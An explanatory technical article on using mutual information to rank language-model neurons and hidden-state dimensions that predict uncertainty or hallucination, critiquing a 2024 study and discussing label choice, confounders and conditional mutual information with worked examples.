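# Mutual-information feature selection for finding neurons that track uncertainty in language models

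## Neurons, uncertainty and mutual information

Mutual-information feature selection is a statistical method for choosing, from a large set of measured quantities, those that carry the most information about a label. Some researchers use it to search large language models for neurons whose output varies with the model's uncertainty. They run the model on many questions, record each candidate neuron's output, and label each question by, for example, whether the model answered it wrongly. They then rank the neurons by their mutual information with the label and call the top ones uncertainty neurons. *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024) concluded from such a ranking that a model contains individual neurons that "can fairly perceive uncertainty".

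In *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) define uncertainty as the dispersion of the model's predictive state, roughly how widely the model is spread over different possible outputs. They point out that this has no ground truth. Confidence, which they define as the model's belief that its prediction is correct, does need a ground truth, and researchers can check correctness against the facts. Ranking units requires a known label, so in practice researchers score them against a stand-in for uncertainty, such as a wrong answer or a query that was absent from the training data. The worked examples below use wrong answers.

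### Neurons and hidden-state dimensions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a list of numbers, called the hidden state, which passes through a stack of layers. After the last layer, a matrix converts the hidden state into a probability for every possible next token.

Each layer changes the hidden state only by adding to it. Leaving out some rescaling steps, Liang and colleagues write the update as

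new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + feed-forward output.

The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward block then takes the old state plus the attention output and processes each token separately. Each layer adds its output to the hidden state, so the state at any depth is the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all the layers below. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this sum the residual stream, and much of the literature uses that name for the hidden state.

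Neurons sit inside the feed-forward block. The block multiplies its input x by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, puts each of those numbers separately through a non-linear function σ, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to get back to the length of the hidden state:

m = σ(W₁x + b₁), output = W₂m + b₂.

A neuron is one entry of m, and its activation is the value of that entry on a given token. Its row of W₁ determines which inputs raise it, and its column of W₂ is the direction in which it changes the hidden state. Many newer models use a gated version of the block, which *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) writes as z = σ(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x, where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. A neuron is then one entry of z. Gated neurons can take large values of either sign, whereas the older activation functions never give outputs far below zero.

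A hidden-state dimension, unlike a neuron, is one coordinate of the vector that passes from layer to layer. Elhage and colleagues note that a feed-forward block typically has four times as many neurons as the hidden state has dimensions, and each layer has its own block. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, has 34 layers of 10,240 neurons, or 348,160 in all, according to *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026). Some papers also use the word "neuron" for hidden-state dimensions. The 9,984 neurons in *Discovering Salient Neurons in deep NLP models* (Durrani, Dalvi and Sajjad, 2023) are 768 coordinates at each of 13 layers, and the "neurons/dimensions" of Ji and colleagues are likewise coordinates of a layer's output.

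This distinction affects how a ranking can be interpreted. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) argues that a neuron is more likely to be meaningful on its own because σ acts on each neuron separately, and that nothing comparable holds for the coordinates of the hidden state. Elhage and colleagues explain that one could rotate the whole hidden state, and rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, without changing the model's behaviour. Suppose one coordinate rises whenever the model is about to err and another is unrelated to error. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees would spread the signal across both coordinates. The rotation would therefore change a ranking of coordinates but not a ranking of feed-forward neurons.

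Trained models depart somewhat from this theory. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, a paper from Anthropic, starts from the finding that individual coordinates have special significance in practice. It tentatively attributes this to Adam, a standard training algorithm that normalises its updates one dimension at a time. A high-scoring hidden-state dimension is therefore not necessarily an accident of the coordinate system, but there is still less reason to treat it as a unit of the computation than there is for a neuron.

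### Probes and AUROC

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a label from a model's activations. Most probes are linear, meaning they multiply each activation by a learned weight, add up the products and convert the total into a probability. If a probe predicts well, the activations contain information about the label. Testing whether the model uses that information requires intervening on the activations.

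To find which neurons matter, Gurnee and colleagues limit a probe to at most k neurons. With k = 1, the probe tests a single neuron. Finding the best k neurons by searching every possible subset is impractical for more than a few, so researchers commonly score each neuron separately and keep the k with the highest scores. Gurnee and colleagues list three scores from earlier work: the difference between a neuron's average activation in the two classes, the size of its weight in a probe trained to use few neurons, and its mutual information with the label.

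AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a score separates two classes, here wrong and correct answers. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer (the positive class) gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct answer (the negative class), with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect, and anything below 0.5 means that the score tends to be higher for correct answers. Cavus and colleagues also report the distance above chance, so an AUROC of 0.811 is listed with a gap of +0.311.

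AUROC needs no cut-off between "high" and "low", which makes it useful when activations change in scale. Gao and colleagues mostly report accuracy, but they use AUROC when they apply a probe trained on a chat-tuned model to its base model. Activation sizes differ between the two models, so a cut-off that suited one would work poorly on the other.

### Entropy and mutual information

The entropy of a label Y measures how uncertain an observer is about it before seeing anything else:

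H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y).

Entropy is measured in bits if the logarithm is base 2 and in nats if it is natural, and one bit is about 0.693 nats. If a model gets half its questions wrong, the right/wrong label has an entropy of 1 bit, the same as a fair coin. If it gets 10% wrong, the entropy is about 0.469 bits, because the label is easier to predict, and always guessing "right" would be correct 90% of the time.

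Conditional entropy, H(Y|X), is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows another quantity X, such as a neuron's activation. For each value of X, take the entropy of the label among the cases with that value, then average over the values, weighting each by how often it occurs. Mutual information (MI) is the difference:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

The uncertainty in these formulas is an observer's uncertainty about the label, which need not be related to the model's uncertainty about its answer. A neuron could have high MI with error even in a model that gives every answer, right or wrong, with near-total confidence.

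Take a neuron and 1,000 questions, half of which the model answered wrongly. Say that the neuron "fires" when its activation exceeds some threshold.

| | Wrong answers | Right answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron fires | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Neuron silent | 200 | 300 | 500 |

Before looking at the neuron, the observer has 1 bit of uncertainty about whether the answer is wrong. The chance of a wrong answer is 0.6 when the neuron fires and 0.4 when it is silent. Both cases have the same entropy, H(0.6) = −0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 log₂ 0.4, or about 0.971 bits. The MI is therefore 1 − 0.971, or about 0.029 bits out of a possible 1.

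The same neuron has an AUROC of 0.6. For a random pair of one wrong and one right answer, it fires only on the wrong one with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. It fires on both or neither with probability 0.48, and these ties count half, which gives 0.36 + 0.24 = 0.6. An observer who guessed "wrong" whenever the neuron fired would be correct 60% of the time.

A neuron that lifts accuracy from 50% to 60% removes only 3% of the uncertainty. Near chance, MI grows roughly with the square of the distance from an even split, so weak associations get very small scores. A neuron that fired on 350 wrong answers and 150 right ones would have an AUROC of 0.7, twice as far from chance as the first neuron, and an MI of about 0.119 bits, four times as much.

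### Why researchers choose it

MI can never exceed H(Y), since no neuron can remove more uncertainty than there was, so the maximum score depends on the model's error rate on the dataset. If the neuron still fires on 60% of wrong answers and 40% of right ones, but the model now errs on only 10% of questions, the AUROC is still 0.6, while the MI drops to about 0.011 bits out of a maximum of 0.469. Differences in MI scores between datasets with different error rates therefore partly reflect the error rates as well as the neurons.

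MI also stays the same under any one-to-one rescaling of the activation, such as doubling it, flipping its sign or (if it is always positive) taking its logarithm. One can recover the old value from the new one, so the label is exactly as predictable as before. This is convenient when neurons in different layers work at different scales. Correlation is also unaffected by a change of unit, but taking a logarithm will usually alter it. However, MI does not show whether a neuron becomes more or less active on errors. A neuron that fires on 200 wrong answers and 300 right ones also scores 0.029 bits, although its AUROC is 0.4. A ranking by MI therefore mixes both kinds of neuron, and the researcher has to go back to the activations to tell them apart.

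MI differs from simpler scores mainly in that it is zero only when the activation and the label are independent, so a dependence of any shape gives a positive value. For example, MI is positive for a neuron whose activation tends to be near +1 or −1 on wrong answers and near zero on right ones.

| Activation | Wrong answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Near +1 | 200 | 100 |
| Near 0 | 100 | 300 |
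| Near −1 | 200 | 100 |

A plot of error rate against activation is U-shaped, with errors in two thirds of the cases at either end and a quarter of those in the middle. The average activation is zero for both wrong and right answers, so the difference between class means and the correlation with error are both zero. The AUROC is 0.5, and a standard linear probe trained on this neuron alone would give it no weight. But the MI is about 0.125 bits, more than four times that of the neuron that fires on 300 wrong answers and 200 right ones.

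Thresholding can destroy such a pattern because it is not a one-to-one rescaling. If a researcher recorded only whether the activation was near +1, the MI would fall from 0.125 to about 0.035 bits.

This shape is plausible in real units, though how often it occurs is an empirical question. Durrani and colleagues trained a classifier to tell whether a word stood at the beginning, middle or end of a sentence. The top hidden-state dimension it picked out was strongly positive at the beginning, near zero in the middle and strongly negative at the end. That dimension has a U-shaped relation to the label "at either edge of the sentence". A neuron with the common ReLU function cannot take strongly negative values, because ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, but a gated neuron can. The advantage of MI also depends on how the researcher measures a neuron's activity. Gao and colleagues use the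 size of each neuron's contribution to the layer's output and ignore the sign, which would turn this U into an upward slope that a linear probe can use.

All these figures treat the counts as exact probabilities. A researcher has only a sample, and estimating MI from it introduces errors.

### Two questions about a top-scoring neuron

Some neuron will rank first even if none of them is related to the label. Among 348,160 neurons, some will line up with the wrong answers in a given set of questions by chance. An association is worth reporting only if it is larger than chance would produce across the whole search and appears again on questions that were not used to choose the neuron.

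MI computed one neuron at a time does not show whether uncertainty is localised. A signal is localised if a few particular neurons carry it and others cannot replace them, and distributed if many different sets of neurons carry it. If a thousand other neurons fired on the same 300 wrong answers and 200 right ones, the original neuron's score would still be 0.029 bits. Cavus and colleagues separate claims of detection, that certain neurons predict hallucinations (fluent but false or unsupported output), from claims of localisation, that the signal is located in those neurons, and single-neuron MI is relevant only to detection.

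## The 2024 study that picked eight dimensions

The claim that MI can identify uncertainty neurons appears to originate with Ji and colleagues, who posted their paper in July 2024 and published it that November at BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analysing neural networks. They mainly asked whether a model's internal state shows, before the model starts its answer, that the answer is likely to be a hallucination. The MI ranking is a short preliminary step. Most of the work went into a probe that takes a whole hidden state as input, and the 84.32% average accuracy in the abstract is for that probe, not the ranked dimensions.

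Ji and colleagues worked mainly with Llama2-7B, an open model from Meta whose hidden state has 4,096 dimensions. They took queries from over 700 datasets covering 15 kinds of task in Super-NaturalInstructions, a large collection of language tasks with written instructions. Most of the datasets are translation (394) or question answering (207), and only 13 are dialogue. Llama2-7B answered every query without retrieving outside documents.

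### The labels

Ji and colleagues labeled the queries by scoring each answer in three ways. An entailment classifier classified the answer as following from the context or reference answer, contradicting it, or doing neither. Rouge-L measured how closely the answer's wording matched the reference. QuestEval, which checks a text by generating questions and comparing the answers to them, measured how faithful the response was to both the source and the reference.

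They labelled a query 1 (faithful) if the classifier found entailment and the other two scores were both above their medians. They labelled it 0 (hallucinated) if the classifier found contradiction or neutrality and both scores were below their medians. Treating each of the three results as a pass or a fail gives eight possible combinations, and the rule labels only two of them.

Ji and colleagues do not say what they did with the other six. They may well have left those queries out, which would make the task easier because all three scores would agree on whether each remaining answer is good or bad. The less the scores agree, the more data this would remove. If the scores were unrelated, only a quarter of the queries would get a label.

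One of the paper's own examples is hard to reconcile with the rule. Llama2-7B correctly translated a Chinese sentence about a sparrow who convinces Tom to use a magic compass, except that it called the sparrow "Maggie". Ji and colleagues reasonably describe this as an unknown query that triggered a hallucination. But the translation shares 11 words, in the same order, with the 13-word reference, which gives a Rouge-L of about 0.88 (using the balanced version of the score). That would be below the median only if more than half of the answers matched their references almost word for word.

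Ji and colleagues did not check the labels by hand, citing cost. The cutoff was also a median, so whether an answer passed depended on how good the other answers in the pool were.

### From 4,096 dimensions to eight

For each query, Ji and colleagues recorded the hidden state at the query's last token, after the last layer. At that point the model has processed the whole query but hasn't started answering, so a signal there could serve as an early warning. They scored each of the 4,096 dimensions by its MI with the label, kept the eight with the highest scores, and plotted them for tasks including dialogue, question answering and translation. Pink dots are "unknown queries" that triggered hallucinations and blue dots are "known queries", which seem to be new names for the two labels. A known query is one that Llama2-7B answered well according to the three scores, whether or not it saw the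 material in training.

They concluded from the plots that "there exist individual neurons within LLM that can fairly perceive uncertainty" and predict future hallucinations. These "neurons" are hidden-state dimensions, not feed-forward neurons. They also suggested the approach could lead to targeted interventions against hallucination.

Ji and colleagues cite three earlier papers in support of using the last token and the last layer, but at least one of these favours a different layer. In *Uncertainty Estimation and Quantification for LLMs*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) found that activations from the middle layer generally predicted correctness better than those from the last. However, they took activations from the answer, while Ji and colleagues took them from the query. When Ji and colleagues trained their own probe on different layers, the deep layers did best. Their choice of layer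 is therefore reasonable for their setting, but their ranking covers only that layer.

The paper omits much of what a reader would need to judge the ranking. Ji and colleagues give no MI values in the text and do not say how many queries they used in the calculation. For the MI estimate, they cite a 2004 paper by Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, whose method uses distances between neighbouring data points, but they give no settings. It is also unclear which estimator they ran, because the 2004 method is for pairs of continuous quantities and the label here has only two values. They report no test of the eight dimensions on queries held back from the ranking, no comparison with randomly chosen dimensions, and no experiment in which they changed the eight values to see whether the answers changed.

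### What the plots can support

Where the pink and blue dots separate, the dimension tends to take different values on the two kinds of query, at least in the data plotted. This is weak evidence of an association. Ji and colleagues chose the eight dimensions out of 4,096 because they had this property, so some of the separation may be luck. The plots also give no error rate. Without an AUROC on new queries, it is hard to say how well any one dimension distinguishes the two kinds of query.

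The choice of eight dimensions doesn't show whether the signal is localised either. Ji and colleagues do not compare the eighth dimension with the ninth or the five-hundredth, so the signal could fall away sharply after the top few or continue through most of the layer. Even a comparison with random dimensions would only partly settle this, because eight well-chosen dimensions could easily beat eight random ones while hundreds of others carried much the same information. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026), a study of medical hallucinations, makes that comparison for neurons and finds that selected neurons beat random ones mainly when the probe uses fewer than about 50.

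Pooling many datasets can also give a high rank to a dimension that only tracks which dataset a query came from. Suppose half the queries come from a hard dataset, on which the model hallucinates 80% of the time, and half from an easy one, on which it hallucinates 20% of the time. A dimension whose value depended only on the dataset would have an MI of about 0.278 bits with the label and an AUROC of 0.8, but it would not help predict which queries within either dataset the model would get wrong. The translation tasks include Spanish into English and Malayalam into Marathi, and the question answering tasks include abstract algebra and reading comprehension, so a dimension that varied with language or subject could rank highly for this reason. Ranking the dimensions separately within each dataset would solve the problem, but Ji and colleagues do not report doing so.

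The position of the eight dimensions also limits how they can affect the answer. They are part of the last layer's output, and attention at later tokens uses only the states that enter each layer. The eight values at the end of the query can therefore affect the answer only through the choice of its first token. Any other information about uncertainty that shapes the rest of the answer must pass through earlier layers, which the ranking did not cover.

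### An earlier version with correlations

Liu and colleagues had made a similar claim in April 2024 with a simpler score. They computed the correlation between each hidden-state dimension and whether the model correctly answered questions from TriviaQA, a trivia dataset. They plotted the dimensions with the largest correlations, positive or negative, and called them uncertainty neurons. They interpreted activity in these neurons as a sign that the model is uncertain about its response. As with the MI plots, the evidence is that the values differ between right and wrong answers.

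Their paper allows a rough check on whether standout dimensions matter much. Liu and colleagues found more strongly correlated dimensions in Gemma-7B and LLaMA3-8B than in LLaMA2-7B, and they describe this as consistent with how well their classifiers performed on the three models. That holds on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but not on TriviaQA, the dataset the correlations come from. On MMLU, the classifiers that used hidden activations had AUROCs of 0.833 for Gemma-7B, 0.830 for LLaMA3-8B and 0.719 for LLaMA2-7B. On TriviaQA, LLaMA2-7B had the highest AUROC, at 0.897 against 0.882 and 0.874 for the other two.

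The model with fewer standout dimensions had the most predictable errors on the same task. This would make sense if much of the signal lay in combinations of individually weak dimensions. The comparison is only suggestive, though, because the models get different questions wrong, and some sets of errors are easier to predict than others.

### The probe behind the 84.32%

Ji and colleagues' main probe takes all 4,096 values of the hidden state at the last query token and passes them through a gated network like the feed-forward block in Llama. The network has 11,008 hidden units, so its two input matrices alone contain about 90 million weights. It can combine dimensions in ways that a ranking of individual dimensions cannot detect, so its accuracy does not show how well eight dimensions would do. Ji and colleagues also tried an ordinary multilayer network, which did slightly worse (81.84%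 against 82.55% on question answering). They report no probe restricted to the eight dimensions.

The 84.32% accuracy is an average over the 15 tasks. Accuracy was 74.22% on dialogue, 76.90% on translation, 88.95% on summarisation and 96.00% on number conversion. Number conversion also had the lowest hallucination rate, so always guessing "faithful" would have done relatively well there. Some of the variation between tasks therefore probably reflects how often the language model hallucinates.

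Ji and colleagues compared the probe with two simpler approaches. The first was to ask Llama2-7B whether it could answer accurately, which worked badly because it nearly always answered yes. The second used the query's perplexity, a measure of how unexpected its wording is to the model, with a cut-off chosen on the training data. This was barely better than chance on translation, at 50.36%, but reached 92.08% on turning structured data into text, which is surprisingly high for a single number about a query's wording. Perplexity might have separated easier datasets from harder ones among the nine in that category, or one label might have been much more common. Either would be a reason for caution about single dimensions that score well on the same kind of data.

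Ji and colleagues also fed the queries to another model, Mistral-7B, and used its hidden states to predict whether Llama2-7B would hallucinate. Accuracy fell only from 82.55% to 81.00% on question answering, and from 76.90% to 73.14% on translation. They emphasise that a model's own states remain the best predictor, but the small drop suggests that the probe relies heavily on features of the query that make it hard for both models. Liu and colleagues found something similar for completed answers. On TriviaQA, Gemma-7B's activations predicted LLaMA2-7B's errors better than LLaMA2-7B's own did, with an AUROC of 0.925 against 0.897.

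Ji and colleagues also trained the probe on a second label, whether the query's subject appeared in the model's training data. They used BBC headlines from 2020 as seen examples and headlines from 2024, after Llama2's release, as unseen ones, and matched the two groups for length and meaning. The probe distinguished the two groups with 80.24% accuracy. They picked the eight dimensions using the hallucination labels, so this result does not support those dimensions either.

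### Transfer between tasks

A probe that detects a general signal of uncertainty should work on translation even if it was trained on question answering. Ji and colleagues tested transfer between the two tasks in both directions. They report accuracy and F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases that the probe flags.

| Trained on | Tested on | F1 | Accuracy (%) |
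|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | Unseen question answering | 64.79 | 73.32 |
| Question answering | Translation | 51.34 | 65.10 |
| Translation | Unseen translation | 74.03 | 73.81 |
| Translation | Question answering | 20.45 | 37.50 |

The probe generalizes reasonably well within a task. A probe trained on question answering reached 78.83% accuracy on ANAH, an outside dataset of annotated hallucinations in question answering. It does much worse on other tasks, and Ji and colleagues conclude that internal states share features within a task but not across tasks.

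The translation-trained probe is wrong on 62.5% of the question answering queries, so reversing its predictions would make it right on 62.5%. The pattern that accompanies hallucination in translation may accompany good answers in question answering. Alternatively, the probe may have given nearly every question the same label, which happened to be the less common one. An AUROC, which does not depend on a cut-off, would help distinguish between these explanations, but Ji and colleagues do not report one.

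A single dimension could still work in both tasks even if the whole probe transfers poorly. With 90 million weights, the probe can easily learn patterns specific to its training data, and these could hide a weaker signal that the tasks share. A direct check would rank the dimensions separately for each task and count how many appear near the top of both lists. Cavus and colleagues cite several studies that treat this kind of overlap as essential evidence for localisation. Ji and colleagues report no such count, and nobody seems to have repeated their MI ranking to get one. Later work on hallucination neurons has used other methods. Gao and colleagues, for example, select feed-forward neurons by their weights in a sparse probe.

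## What the uncertainty label measures

An MI ranking finds neurons that are informative about whatever label the researcher chose. If the label is whether the model's answer is wrong, calling the selected neurons uncertainty neurons assumes that models are uncertain when they are wrong and certain when they are right. That assumption is often false. Researchers have used at least five labels, and each supports a different claim about the neurons it selects.

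### Five labels

The most common label is whether the model's answer was wrong. Assigning it requires a reference answer and a rule for comparing the model's answer with it. Liang and colleagues point out that papers use different rules, such as an exact match or equivalence in meaning, but compare their results anyway. The label also depends on facts outside the model. If a country elects a new president, a correct answer can become wrong even though every activation in the model stays the same.

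A second label is whether the query's subject appeared in the training data. Researchers rarely have that data, so Ji and colleagues relied on the dates of news headlines. Their unseen headlines were therefore all more recent than the seen ones, and a dimension could separate the two groups by responding to names that were in the news in 2024. Matching the groups for length and meaning reduces this problem but probably doesn't remove it. Ji and colleagues also acknowledge that models hallucinate about material they have seen.

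Next-token entropy is the entropy of the model's probabilities for the next token over the whole vocabulary. It needs no reference answer and takes a single run of the model, but it counts differences in wording as uncertainty. For example, "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are the same answer but start with different tokens, as Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) point out in *Semantic Entropy Probes*.

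Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, is meant to fix this. The researcher samples several answers to the same question (Kossen and colleagues use ten), sorts them into clusters with the same meaning, and computes the entropy of the clusters. Two answers belong together if a classifier finds that each implies the other. In the simplest version, which *HalluScan* (2026) sets out, the probability of a cluster is the share of the answers in it:

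p_k = (answers in cluster k) / (all answers), H_sem = −Σ p_k log p_k.

If six of ten answers give the year 1912, three give 1913 and one gives 1915, the semantic entropy is about 1.30 bits. It would be zero if all ten agreed and 3.32 bits if all ten differed.

The last label is the confidence the model states when asked. It depends on how well the model can report on itself. Llama2-7B's replies were nearly always yes, so a label based on them would have hardly any variation for a neuron to track.

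The five labels disagree in fairly ordinary cases:

| Label | Same wrong answer every time | Many good answers | One answer, many wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Unseen in training | Often seen | Often seen | Often seen |
| Next-token entropy | Usually low | High | High |
| Semantic entropy | Low | High | Low |
| Stated confidence | Usually high | Depends on the model | Usually high |

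The confident error in the first column is the most serious problem for treating errors as uncertainty. *The DECK Taxonomy* sorts hallucinations by whether repeated answers agree and whether the model gives its tokens high probability, and finds that different types need different detection methods. Ranking neurons against wrong answers would mix these types, while ranking them against semantic entropy would put an error that the model repeats every time in the same class as a well-known fact.

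A model's hidden state may contain signs of uncertainty that its answers do not. Liang and colleagues describe a case in which a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, repeatedly gives the same wrong answer to a maths question while its hidden state lies near a direction associated with uncertainty. This single case illustrates why low semantic entropy does not prove that a model has no internal signal of error.

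Kossen and colleagues tested how much the label matters by training two sets of linear probes on the same hidden states, one to predict correctness and the other to predict high or low semantic entropy. They used both to detect wrong answers. The probes did about equally well on the datasets they were trained on. On datasets left out of training, the semantic entropy probes' average AUROC was higher by 0.022 to 0.105, depending on the model and answer length. One explanation they offer is that a correctness probe learns which topics in the training data the model is bad at, which helps little on other datasets.

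These probes use the whole hidden state, so they do not show which dimensions each label would select. *Clustered Self-Assessment* (2026) trains probes on the same states with correctness, semantic entropy and a self-assessment score as labels, and adds a penalty that sets many of the weights to zero. Comparing the dimensions that keep non-zero weights under each label would show how much the selection depends on the label.

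### Missing knowledge and open-ended questions

High entropy can mean that the model lacks knowledge or that the question has many good answers. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, while aleatoric uncertainty would remain even with more knowledge. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives a fair coin toss as an example of aleatoric uncertainty, since no amount of training data would let a model predict heads with more than 50% confidence.

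The classical way to separate the two, as Liang and colleagues explain, is to imagine many versions of the model, with different parameters θ, that all fit the training data. For a query x and output y,

H(y|x) = average over θ of H(y|x,θ) + I(y;θ|x).

The entropy of the average prediction is the sum of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Suppose two equally plausible versions of the model answer a yes/no question. If one gives "yes" a probability of 1 and the other gives it 0, their average prediction is 50/50, which has 1 bit of entropy, all of it epistemic. If both predict 50/50, the total is still 1 bit, but all of it is aleatoric. The epistemic part is the mutual information between the output and the model's parameters, and it does not involve any particular neuron.

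This is impractical for large language models because nobody can compute the full range of parameters that would fit the data. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, by Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), used a larger model as a substitute. If a small model is unsure of the next token and a large one is confident, the small model probably lacks knowledge. If both are unsure, the text may be open-ended. For example, many words could naturally follow "Vänern is", but only one natural continuation follows "Vänern is the largest lake in".

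In one of their main experiments, Ahdritz and colleagues ran LLaMA 7B and LLaMA 65B on Wikipedia articles created after the models' training data ended. They kept tokens for which the small model's entropy was between 2 and 3 bits. They labeled a token "epistemic-like" if the large model's entropy was below 0.2 bits, and "aleatoric-like" if it was within 0.1 bits of the small model's. A linear probe on a middle layer of the small model separated the two classes with an AUROC of 0.93. A threshold on the small model's entropy reached only 0.54, so the probe was using information beyond the entropy value.

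The probe also worked on other kinds of text without further training. Its AUROC was 0.88 on Stack Exchange, a set of question-and-answer forums, 0.81 on European Parliament proceedings and 0.79 on computer code. Transfer was weaker for a pair of Pythia models, where the AUROC of the same kind of probe fell from 0.87 on Wikipedia to 0.67 on code. Ahdritz and colleagues found that the first layer of the small Pythia model already contained enough information for the task, so some of the accuracy may come from shallow cues in the words.

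They also tried a test that needs no training, in which they gave the small model a prompt with one of its own candidate continuations, followed by the same prompt again. The model should tend to copy the continuation if it lacks a fact, and mostly ignore it if the prompt is open-ended. The test separated the classes with an AUROC of about 0.7 on LLaMA 7B but failed on Pythia.

The main weakness is the "aleatoric-like" class, which Ahdritz and colleagues describe as a catch-all. It includes facts that neither model knows. They tried to get better labels by using a database of facts to write prompts in both directions, such as asking for a book's author (one answer) and for a book by an author (many answers), but they could not make the set of prompts diverse enough.

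Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, succeeded with a similar idea and added a third type of question. They made 539 sets of three related questions, using GPT-5 to rewrite the questions and people to check the results. Each set has a question with a single correct answer, a question with more than one correct answer (such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and a question missing a detail needed to answer it. They then tested 16 uncertainty scores on five models, measuring how well each score ranked answers for rejection on a scale where 0 is no better than rejecting at random and 1 is perfect.

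| Score | One answer | Several valid answers | One answer, mixed with ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average next-token entropy | 0.593 | 0.405 | 0.445 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

All 16 scores did worse when missing knowledge wasn't the only source of uncertainty. When a question had several valid answers, the scores for good answers were too high. A model that divides its probability equally among eight desert animals has 3 bits of entropy, even if it knows that all eight live in deserts. With ambiguous questions, the scores were too low because models tended to settle on one interpretation and answer it confidently. The sizes of the drops need careful interpretation, because an answer to an ambiguous question counted as correct only if the model asked for clarification. Models almost never did, so nearly all the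 ambiguous questions counted as errors.

Other papers agree that ambiguity is a problem but differ on how large it is. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) finds that current uncertainty scores fall close to chance on ambiguous questions. *MAQA* (2024) finds that AUROC falls much less on ambiguous questions than on questions with several correct answers, and suggests this is because most ambiguous questions still call for a single answer.

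Ambiguity also fits poorly into the two categories, because the person asking can remove it. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) reports that clarifying a question greatly reduced uncertainty when the uncertainty came from the question, but had little effect when the model lacked knowledge. The reduction in uncertainty after clarification could therefore serve as a label for ambiguity. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) argues that sampled answers are a poor label for ambiguity, because a model that knows about only one "championship in 2024" will answer consistently when asked who won it.

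A neuron selected for high entropy might therefore respond to missing knowledge or to phrases like "name one of". Goloburda and colleagues did not test methods that use internal states, but their sets of three would suit such a test. A neuron that tracks missing knowledge should be more active when the model gets the single-answer version wrong than when it answers the open-ended version well.

### A neuron that tracks difficulty

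Even with a well-chosen label, a neuron can score highly because it and the label both depend on a third factor, called a confounder. This could happen with the pooled datasets of Ji and colleagues. The neuron need not follow the confounder perfectly. Suppose half of 1,000 questions are hard and the model gets 80% of them wrong, while the other half are easy and it gets 20% wrong. A neuron fires on 90% of the hard questions and 10% of the easy ones, and within each group its firing is unrelated to error.

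| | Fires, wrong | Fires, right | Silent, wrong | Silent, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 360 | 90 | 40 | 10 |
| Easy | 10 | 40 | 90 | 360 |
| All | 370 | 130 | 130 | 370 |

Across all questions, the model is wrong 74% of the time when the neuron fires and 26% of the time when it doesn't. The neuron's MI with error is 1 − H(0.74), or about 0.17 bits, and its AUROC is 0.74. But the error rate is 80% on hard questions and 20% on easy ones, whether or not the neuron fires, so the neuron adds no information about error once the question's difficulty is known.

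Conditional mutual information measures what a neuron X adds about a label Y for an observer who already knows a third variable Z:

I(X;Y|Z) = H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X,Z).

Conditional MI is the average of the MI computed separately for each value of Z, weighted by how often each value occurs. In the example, knowing the difficulty leaves 0.722 bits of uncertainty about error. Knowing the neuron's activation as well leaves the same 0.722 bits, so the conditional MI is zero.

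Conditioning can also reveal a relationship that ordinary MI misses. Suppose a neuron fires on 60% of wrong answers and 40% of right ones in history, and these rates are reversed in chemistry. If the subjects are equally common and the model gets half the questions wrong in each, the ordinary MI is zero, but the conditional MI given the subject is 0.029 bits.

### Holding other variables fixed

Difficulty is hard to measure directly, so in practice researchers hold fixed the things that vary with it or could otherwise separate the classes. The main ones are:

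- Topic. A neuron that responds to chemistry will predict errors if the model is bad at chemistry.
- Length. If wrong answers tend to be longer, a neuron that tracks length will look informative. Goloburda and colleagues checked that answers to their different types of question had similar lengths.
- Answer format. Kossen and colleagues got very high AUROCs for Llama-2-7B on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, even from early layers. They think the probe was probably recognising yes/no questions, which have lower semantic entropy because there are few possible answers.
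- Token position. Models are often unsure what follows a full stop, for example. Ahdritz and colleagues therefore balanced the classes so that each preceding token was equally common in both.
- Output probability. A neuron may add nothing to what the model's own probabilities already show. This is why Ahdritz and colleagues compared tokens within a narrow band of entropy.

Stratifying means dividing the data into groups with similar values of the confounder and ranking neurons by their average MI within the groups, which estimates conditional MI. Matching means pairing each wrong answer with a right one that has the same value of the confounder, and dropping the rest. In the difficulty example, matching would give 100 pairs of hard questions and 100 pairs of easy ones. The neuron would fire on 100 of the 200 wrong answers and 100 of the 200 right ones, so its MI would be zero. The drawback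 is that 600 of the 1,000 questions go unused.

*NeuroActiSep* (Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi, 2026) uses matched pairs of answers to select feed-forward neurons. Each of the 4,000 pairs contains one truthful and one hallucinated answer to questions about the same type of relation, such as a person's native language. No relation type made up more than 10% of the data. Matching controls for the kind of fact but not for how obscure it is, so a neuron that responds to rare names could still rank highly.

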